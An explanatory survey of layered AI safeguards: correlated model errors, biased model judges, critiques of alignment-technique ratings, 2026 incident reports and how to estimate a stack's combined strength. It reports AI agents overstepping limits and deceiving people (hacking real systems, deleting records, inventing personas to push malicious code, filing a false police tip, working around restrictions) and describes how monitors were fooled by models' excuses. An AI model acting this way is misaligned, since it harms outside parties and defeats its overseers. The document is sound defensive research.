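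*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of agreement between models that takes their accuracy into account. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to complete agreement, their CAPA score is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. In this simple case, the score equals the correlation coefficient between the models' mistakes. For questions with more options, CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

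Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty didn't explain much of the trend.

### Developer, architecture and capability

Using a model from a different developer reduces the overlap only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Sharing a basic architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where their results imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models, even if they come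 from different companies. On Hugging Face the difference is about 5 points.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to 400 prompts. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. At those rates, two of the models would both be wrong about 21% of the time, compared with 8% with independent errors.

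Among six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar result in simulated financial markets, where the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 55% of pairs of faulty programs by different coding agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs by the same agent.

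Errors in the tests could explain part of the link with capability. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of questions and two models both answer those correctly, the test records a shared mistake each time. When each model's recorded error rate is 40%, this creates a correlation of only about 0.03 between models whose real mistakes are independent. When the rate is 4%, the correlation is about 0.49, because half of the recorded mistakes are errors in the key. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed their correlations, but they did this with the small open models, for which the effect should be weak.

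Nogueira and colleagues tested AI models by running the programs they wrote, which depends less on anybody's opinion of the right answer. They found the opposite trend. The stronger models' programs had more distinctive failures, and the pairs with the most similar failures were pairs of weak models. Programs by the same strong model still tended to fail together. The evidence that two leading models share many mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence that models share more mistakes as they improve.

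### Panels of judges and separate blocks

Overlapping mistakes reduce the value of a vote more than the value of a stack. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts n votes with an average correlation of r into an equivalent number of independent votes:

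equivalent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

This gives 2.2 for the nine models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

But all nine models were wrong together on only 5.1% of the questions, while the best model alone was wrong on 28%. If the models were filters and any one of them could block an attack, a similar overlap in errors would make the joint miss rate less than a fifth of the best filter's. If the models' errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on about 0.004% of the questions.

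Copies of a single model add even less to a vote. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies that forecast the same events, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone.

Researchers don't yet know why separately developed models share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests three possible causes: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but even excellent forecasters would share errors about events that nobody could foresee. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause by giving three small models further training on preferences,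 and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly. The experiment was brief and used only one training method, so preference training could still contribute to shared mistakes in leading models.

A company can still look for models that differ in practice. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They compressed pairs of answers together, as in a zip file. Two texts with similar patterns compress into a smaller file than two unrelated texts. They then corrected for character frequency so that the measure reflected the order of the characters.

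After correction for chance, the pairs of models whose answers differed most by this measure shared about half as many wrong answers on ten other tests as the most similar pairs did. Differences in the meaning of the answers didn't predict how many wrong answers a pair shared. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so a company could use it to choose candidates for a second filter. But the overall relationship was weak, and the company would still have to test its chosen pair on attacks.

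### One family as product, filter and tester

It is convenient to use one family of models for the product, the filter that guards it and the program that tests both, but the models may then share mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to measure this risk for AI-written software. Engineers divide the rate at which the checking model misses the writing model's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from other sources. If those rates are 20% and 8%, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the two models' failures are independent. According to the paper, nobody had yet measured the overlap across all three roles.

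The tester can do more damage than the filter because its results affect what the company believes about the whole stack. Suppose a filter misses 2% of attacks in styles that its model family handles well and 60% in styles it handles badly. Real attackers use the difficult styles 10% of the time, but a tester from the same family uses them only 1% of the time. The test gives a miss rate of about 2.6%, when the real rate is 7.8%.

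A judge from the same family might miss some of the harmful answers, making the result look even better. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Even after adjusting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models whose mistakes were similar to their own.

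This bias varies a lot between models. *GAUGE* (2026) found that a Claude judge favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to a GPT judge, although the two judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a Gemini judge scored its own answers almost a point higher than GPT-5 and Claude did, but GPT-5 and Claude scored their own answers slightly lower than the other judges did. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found no consistent favouritism in a judge from the same family as the product. A company therefore has to check its own judge, for example by having people label a sample of the same answers.

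How a company presents an action to a monitor can also affect the monitor's judgment. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge the same action more favourably when the conversation implies that they took it themselves. Using a different model as the monitor may not help if the conversation still presents the action as the monitor's own earlier turn.

Several layers from one model family can still add protection, as Anthropic's combination of a probe and a Claude classifier showed. A filter from another company may have learned from much of the same public data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists six things that two roles can share: data, model ancestry, training procedure, software tools, method of checking and the standard they check against. Changing the supplier mostly affects the ancestry and the training procedure. A rule-based program that checks for a particular flaw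 also uses a different method, so it can catch that flaw even if every language model misses it.

### Dung and Mai's ratings of alignment techniques

Dung and Mai rated seven alignment techniques, which are methods developers use to make a model safe in the first place, against seven conditions that might make them fail.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers those people would rate highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces many of the human raters with an AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor, such as a smaller model, provides the training examples for a stronger model.

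Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for AIs to solve, and the developer then trains a stronger AI on the combined results. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposal to build systems that explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of their own.

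"Yes" in this table means that Dung and Mai rated the technique as vulnerable.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
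| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training for good behaviour generalises dangerously | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

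RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are easy to add to current models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have identical ratings, and RLHF differs only on collusion, because people provide its feedback. All three depend on a supervisor who can recognise good work. Goel and colleagues' experiments give some support for concern about this dependence. In weak-to-strong training, the stronger model improved more when its mistakes differed from its supervisor's, so this training should help less if models' mistakes become more alike.

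Dangerous generalisation affects six of the seven techniques. A model might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training. Dung and Mai exempt Scientist AI because it aims to remove the model's goals instead of training the model to have good ones.

They consider debate and representation engineering the most promising combination. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering misses. Collusion and tasks that are hard to check should have little effect on representation engineering. Of the conditions in the table, only dangerous generalisation clearly threatens both.

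### Problems with the ratings

The ratings are Dung and Mai's own judgement, which they call highly exploratory, and their explanations sometimes contradict the table. They write that AIs working on different parts of a task in iterated amplification may deceive or collude, but the table lists the technique as safe from both. They conclude that extreme capability growth is a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table marks that failure mode as unclear. In their discussion, they also write that representation engineering isn't prone to dangerous generalisation, although they describe it as prone to this in both the table and the explanation.

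These differences affect the recommendations. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these techniques have the fewest failure modes. If the table matched their explanations, iterated amplification would have four failure modes, twice as many as representation engineering.

Debate's favourable rating for deception is also doubtful. The rating relies on proofs that honest debaters can win under idealised conditions. But according to the table, debaters may collude, and two deceptive models that cooperate have no reason to expose each other.

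Even an accurate table wouldn't show how correlated two techniques' failures are. Suppose a condition occurs 10% of the time, and two techniques each fail in 30% of those cases and never otherwise. Each fails 3% of the time overall. They fail together 3% of the time if they always fail in the same cases, 0.9% of the time if their failures are independent once the condition occurs, and never if they fail in different cases. The table would show "Yes" for both techniques in all three situations. Counting the shared rows also treats every condition as equally likely and equally serious.

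The cost row differs from the others because an expensive technique is missing when nobody adopts it, not when it fails under pressure. Costs also add up, so a developer who could afford either debate or Scientist AI might be unable to afford both.

More basically, several of these techniques aren't separate layers. RLHF and RLAIF both change the same model, which gives one answer, so an attack never has to get past one and then the other, as it may have to with a chat service's input and output filters. Multiplying the techniques' failure rates, as in Dung and Mai's example of ten independent techniques, makes little sense unless each technique can stop the harm even when the others have failed. Further training could also undo what earlier training achieved. Scientist AI could be a separate layer if a developer used it to check another system's actions, a use that Dung and Mai mention.

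Some of the techniques may not work together. Dung and Mai consider RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering largely compatible, since developers can apply them to a model that has already learned most of its abilities. In debate and iterated amplification, however, a model is supposed to acquire its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process. Scientist AI needs a different kind of training from the start. Techniques that can't be combined could still be useful as replacements if the current method stops working.

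### How to test the table

Some experiments have found techniques failing together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who gave a model a hidden behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The combination of RLHF, training on examples of good answers, and adversarial training could fail to remove it. As another warning sign, Goel and colleagues point to unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse, but later work found that the two had similar effects.

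The row about narrow training would be a good place to start a systematic test, because researchers know how to produce the problem. Training a model only to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers could apply different alignment techniques to copies of one model, train every copy on the insecure code, and ask each the same questions. They could then measure how often two copies misbehave on the same question and compare this with the product of their separate misbehavior rates.

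Some questions will provoke more misbehaviour than others in any model, so the experiment needs a baseline. Two copies trained with the same technique but different random starting points would show how much overlap to expect when the technique doesn't change. Alotaibi and Ahmed got a similar baseline for safeguards by repeating an attack on an unprotected model. The researchers would also have to train another copy with both techniques and test it.

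Deception and extreme capability are harder to test. Researchers can plant a deceptive behaviour, but one that a model develops on its own might respond differently to training. Nobody can experiment on systems far more capable than today's. A developer will still need expert judgement for these rows. Experts could make it more useful by separately estimating how likely each condition is, how often each technique would fail under it, and how often two techniques would fail together. A developer could then see where the experts disagree and which estimates affect the result most.

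## Incident reports and outside reviews of deployed safeguards

Laboratory tests leave out the people who run the safeguards. Staff decide which layers to switch on, who responds to an alarm and how much risk to accept, and these decisions can make several layers fail at once. Most evidence of this comes from incident reports, but a useful account of how it happens comes from nuclear security.

### How added protection can backfire

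After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States hurried to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Sagan (2004) recounts that experts who testified to Congress strongly supported this, but argues that more guards might make the facilities less secure.

One danger is common-mode error, in which added protection introduces something that can defeat several layers at once, such as a guard who helps thieves. If each guard independently has a 0.1% chance of being willing to do this, a force of 50 has about a 5% chance of including at least one such guard, and a force of 100 has almost a 10% chance. Sagan also warned of social shirking, where people who share a duty leave it to each other, and of overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take greater risks, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster.

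In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn suggested further side effects, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team, and cited interviews as some evidence that these effects were happening at American nuclear plants. But Bunn also pointed out that such arguments only show that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. More guards could still bring a substantial benefit, as Sagan acknowledged.

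### The UK test with open internet access

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The data came from an AI agent that was supposed to be solving a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent had instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier.

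AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Nine of these runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had left out two layers on purpose. It had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which block help with hacking, to measure the most that the models could do, and it had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The alert came from general security monitoring, after the agent had acted. The sandbox around the test held, but no agent tried to break out of it, so the incident provides no evidence of the sandbox's strength.

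Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that the internet was open and the classifiers were off. The outcome is more informative about the models' alignment training, which was the main developer safeguard still in place. AISI hadn't told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with such training needed these instructions. The testers had left out one layer because they were confident in another, which resembles Sagan's overcompensation. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and says it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as the models became more capable.

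The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI writes that the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance. These people had not agreed to be part of AISI's safeguards, and another maintainer might have been less careful.

AISI then studied why the training had failed. In simulated versions of the test, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. AISI (2026) adds that telling the model its target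 was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

AISI concludes that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic has written that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail. This is the opposite of social shirking, since each organisation wants its own layer to work without relying on the other's.

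### One contractor's mistake at two companies

Anthropic had already found more damaging incidents in its own tests. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The cyber safeguards were off, as is standard in such tests. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in the exercise, downloaded the real company's user data and deleted records.

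The same outside partner had built all four exercises. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control of Rogue Hacker AIs* reports that this partner, Irregular, made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models, which also hacked a real target. One contractor's error therefore removed the same layer at two competing companies, whatever other safeguards each had.

In another of the four cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. It tried to abort, but a second configuration error kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into a third party's machine and collected login details there. Its attempts to stop were of little use without a working abort command.

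Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its first search for incidents covered about 141,000 records of tests that it thought might have had internet access, and found three cases. The search missed another set of records with internet access, so a fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, selecting 9.2 million with signs of internet access for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which is reassuring, although Claude was reviewing models from its own family.

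### Replaying the incidents with other monitors

Anthropic also tested whether safeguards it uses elsewhere would have stopped three of these attacks. The results are unusually useful evidence about layering because the different safeguards were tested on the same real incidents. One safeguard, auto mode, checks each action an agent proposes before the agent can take it. Another, an offline monitor, checks the records afterwards.

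| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 7% of actions | Denies 55% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flags about 1% of actions and probably misses the incident | Catches the incident because the model wrote that it had caused harm | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack |

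The cyber classifiers look most likely to stop the attacks, since a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. But they also reacted to the instructions for the exercise, before the model had done anything. Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests because they flag so much legitimate security testing, so they were absent during the attacks.

Auto mode and the offline monitor failed on different incidents. Auto mode allowed most of the research model's actions, possibly because they looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which its instructions permitted. The offline monitor probably would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's chain of thought kept describing the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions instead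 of 1%.

Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, because the monitor caught the research model only through what it wrote about the harm and flagged nothing in the model's actions. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would probably have caught all three incidents, but would also raise more false alarms.

The Mythos 5 case shows how training and monitoring can fail together. The excuse that accompanied the model's attack also led the monitor to permit it. If a developer tested this monitor only on misbehaviour without such excuses, the measured miss rate would be far lower than the actual rate in cases where training has failed this way.

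Three incidents are too few to estimate how much the safeguards' misses overlap. Anthropic's newest monitor, which looks for attempts to leave a test environment, reliably caught the attacks, but engineers had recently built it to detect this kind of behaviour, and it may do worse on unfamiliar kinds.

### Restrictions that the model worked around

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious incidents on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

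An agent can therefore act like an adaptive attacker even when its user has no harmful intention. When one approach is refused, the agent may try another. Auto mode gives the agent the reason for a refusal and lets it continue, much like a service that reveals which filter blocked a request. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying a similar action, but it made only simple changes and auto mode blocked it again. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the newer monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This gives the agent less opportunity to try other approaches.

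In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, so, as in the UK test, a safeguard on the receiving end limited the damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both 2026) report that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Monitoring this slow can help a company prevent a repeat, but it can't stop an individual harmful action.

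*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Unlike a monitor, this layer doesn't depend on judging the model's intentions. But it makes the tests less realistic, so AISI wants finely adjustable network controls for its own tests, with a specific justification required for any internet access.

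### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps didn't need AI.

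An AI tool with access to internal systems is like an insider in a guard force. Other safeguards may treat its actions as authorized, so an attacker who takes control of it may not have to defeat them. An AI monitor poses the same risk if it can read confidential records or change settings, and less risk if it can only raise an alarm. The theft doesn't show how much difference the tool made, though, because attackers who spent months deceiving people might have found another way in.

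### METR's review and the limits of monitoring

An outside review can reveal weaknesses that haven't yet caused an incident. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

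The reason for the low risk matters because capabilities change quickly. Suppose safeguards miss 20% of a misaligned model's attempts to cause a catastrophe, and 1% of the missed attempts succeed. Then 0.2% of all attempts succeed. If the next model succeeded in 50% of missed attempts, the overall rate would rise to 10% with the same safeguards. It would rise further if that model were also better at evading them.

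METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Estimates of the stack's strength based only on published material would probably have been too optimistic.

METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to confidential information and staff, and AISI said in its incident report that it intended to have METR review the UK test too. A reviewer who sees several organisations' records can notice a problem they share, such as a contractor's error. But if METR tends to overlook a certain kind of failure, all these reviews could miss it.

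Much of today's monitoring relies on what models write while they work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for monitoring and that other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

One alternative is to translate a model's internal activity into text. This could help in cases like the Mythos 5 incident, because a monitor would no longer depend entirely on the model's own explanation of its actions. But when Anthropic used internal activity to study that incident, it found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes that the company already runs production monitors based on these tools, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

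### From incidents to failure rates

Incident reports are most useful for showing how layers fail together. An engineer who has read about these cases can check whether a model's excuses affect its monitor, whether the command to abandon a task works, and whether a contractor has disconnected the test from the internet. These problems would not be obvious from each layer's miss rate alone.

The reports are much less useful for estimating how often layers fail together, because attacks that a layer stopped often go unreported. Suppose 10,000 attacks meet two layers that each miss 10%. If the layers fail independently, 100 attacks get past both. If their misses overlap heavily, 600 might. The individual reports could look the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires counting the attacks that one layer missed and the other stopped, which number 900 for each layer in the first case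 and 400 in the second.

Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, is voluntary. A company that searches harder and publishes more will seem to have more incidents than one that doesn't look. Reports of near misses help correct this. For example, Anthropic disclosed that models in its recent internal tests had exploited various errors in their sandbox setup without compromising any outside system.

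The first explanation of an incident can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

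The UK test does provide a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts it at nine of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5, and AISI's figures give one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures describe the models' own restraint during a difficult exercise with other safeguards switched off, so they can't be used as the failure rate of a complete stack. Some instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution, and the runs weren't independent because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

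Researchers can learn more from a single incident by rerunning the model from a chosen point. The internal research model in Anthropic's tests stopped attacking once it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic repeatedly reran the model from that moment, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns, which suggests that its training was not a dependable last layer.

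## Estimating the strength of a particular stack

The strength of a company's safeguards depends on its layers, how people can access its model and which attackers it expects, so the company can't look it up. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge such safeguards. It also finds that current tests mostly cover the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

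The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers an outline. They state what the safeguards must prevent and who the attacker is, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. A company can turn the outline into an estimate of a stack's combined strength in seven steps:

1. State the harm and the attacker.
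2. List the routes to the model and the layers on each route.
3. Run the same attacks against every layer separately.
4. Compare the joint misses with the product of the miss rates.
5. Have informed testers attack the whole stack.
6. Convert their results into the time or money an attacker would need.
7. Report a range for low and high overlap between the layers.

Suppose an imaginary company runs a chat service. All the numbers for this company, in the text and in the tables, are illustrative.

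### The harm, the attacker and the routes

The company is worried that somebody will use its model to make a chemical weapon. It expects this to be attempted by novices working alone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines them as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts write 40 questions that such a person would need answered. A government laboratory would need different answers and could spend far more, so the company would have to make a separate estimate for it.

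People can reach the model in three ways.

| Route | Model's refusals | Input filter | Output filter | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Account monitoring |
| Business customers | Yes | No | Yes | Identity check, account monitoring |
| Approved researchers | Yes | No | No | Vetting, account monitoring |

GovAI recommends reporting on each major version of a service separately for this reason, since one model may have different safeguards for different users.

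A layer can be in an attack's path and still be unable to stop it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* shows this with assumed detection rates for several kinds of request. If a user types malicious instructions directly, the model refuses 60% of the time, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% get through. None of these layers stops a request for a document the user has no right to see; only access control on the documents does, lowering the success rate from 100% to 2%. Before testing, a company can list which layers could stop each kind of attack to find the kinds that only one layer can stop.

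These figures assume that the layers fail independently. According to the book, this assumption can be wrong, for example when neither filter can read Telugu written in Latin script.

### Running the same attacks against every layer

The company collects 1,000 attacks based on its 40 questions and runs all of them against each layer with the other layers switched off. To test the output filter alone, engineers need a copy of the model without refusal training, because otherwise the model may refuse and leave the filter no harmful answer to check. They record each layer's decision on each attack, as the Columbia researchers did for spam, so that they can count the attacks that more than one layer misses.

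A model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing a prompt once on a small Llama model gave the same verdict as the majority of 20 runs only 92.5% of the time, and it recommends at least three runs. An attacker needs only one success, so the company counts an attack as missed if it gets through in any run.

Anyone estimating a stack's strength also has to decide how to count attacks that a layer passes to a human reviewer. One AI judge in Yang's tests passed on 47 of 560 harmful actions this way. Counting such cases as missed rather than stopped reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right choice depends on whether a reviewer is available and stops the action in time. The company's layers don't use human review, so it doesn't have to make this choice.

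| Layers that missed the attack | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 565 |
| Refusals only | 180 |
| Input filter only | 85 |
| Output filter only | 35 |
| Refusals and input filter | 70 |
| Refusals and output filter | 20 |
| Input filter and output filter | 15 |
| All three | 30 |

The rows add up to 300 attacks missed by the refusals, 200 by the input filter and 100 by the output filter. The product rule predicts that 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6% of attacks, or 6, will get past all three, but 30 did, five times as many.

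The same table covers the other routes. Business customers skip the input filter, so 20 + 30 = 50 attacks would get through. Approved researchers face only the refusals, which let through 300.

The table also shows how much each layer adds to the public app. The output filter stops 70 of the 100 attacks that the other two layers miss, while the input filter stops only 20 of the 50 that the layers besides it miss. Lowering one layer's miss rate doesn't always help the stack. In Yang's tests, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20% but added nothing to a stack with three AI judges, because the judges already caught the actions that the extra rules caught.

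If the 1,000 attacks are independent, the 30 joint misses give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4.3%. But test collections often contain many rewordings of the same attack, which tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur (2026) corrects for this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, using the same formula that Kohli used for panels of judges. If the company's 1,000 attacks come in groups of ten rewordings, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, each group counts as about 5.3 independent attacks and the full set as about 526.

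### Testing the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements that researchers often confuse. Building a new attack against each layer shows which harmful requests an attacker can get past that layer. Sending the same prompts to every layer, as the company has just done, shows whether the layers fail on the same inputs. Only an attack on the assembled stack shows what the company will face, and neither of the other measurements reliably predicts the result. Alotaibi and Ahmed say they confused the first two in an earlier version of their work.

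The company therefore hires ten testers, tells them which layers the public app uses and gives each 40 hours. They get 40 useful answers in 200 tries, a success rate of 20%. This is far above the saved attacks' 3%, and it could exceed even the output filter's 10% miss rate because the testers changed the attacks.

The average hides large differences. One tester found a reusable disguise and got 15 of the 40 answers, while three testers got none.

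A test like this is informative only if the testers are at least as capable as the expected attackers and try hard. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with a record of defeating safeguards, paying them large sums for successes, and giving them at least as much information as an attacker would have. Testers shouldn't own shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer not to delay a release.

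### What zero failures can show

Companies often report that no attack succeeded. If each of n independent attacks has probability p of success, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n failed attacks the company can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attacks without a success.

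Public test collections are much smaller. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A perfect result on AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520, shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would get a perfect result 95% of the time, so the result hardly distinguishes it from a much safer model. Small tests are better for common failures, because 299 clean trials are enough to show a rate below 1%.

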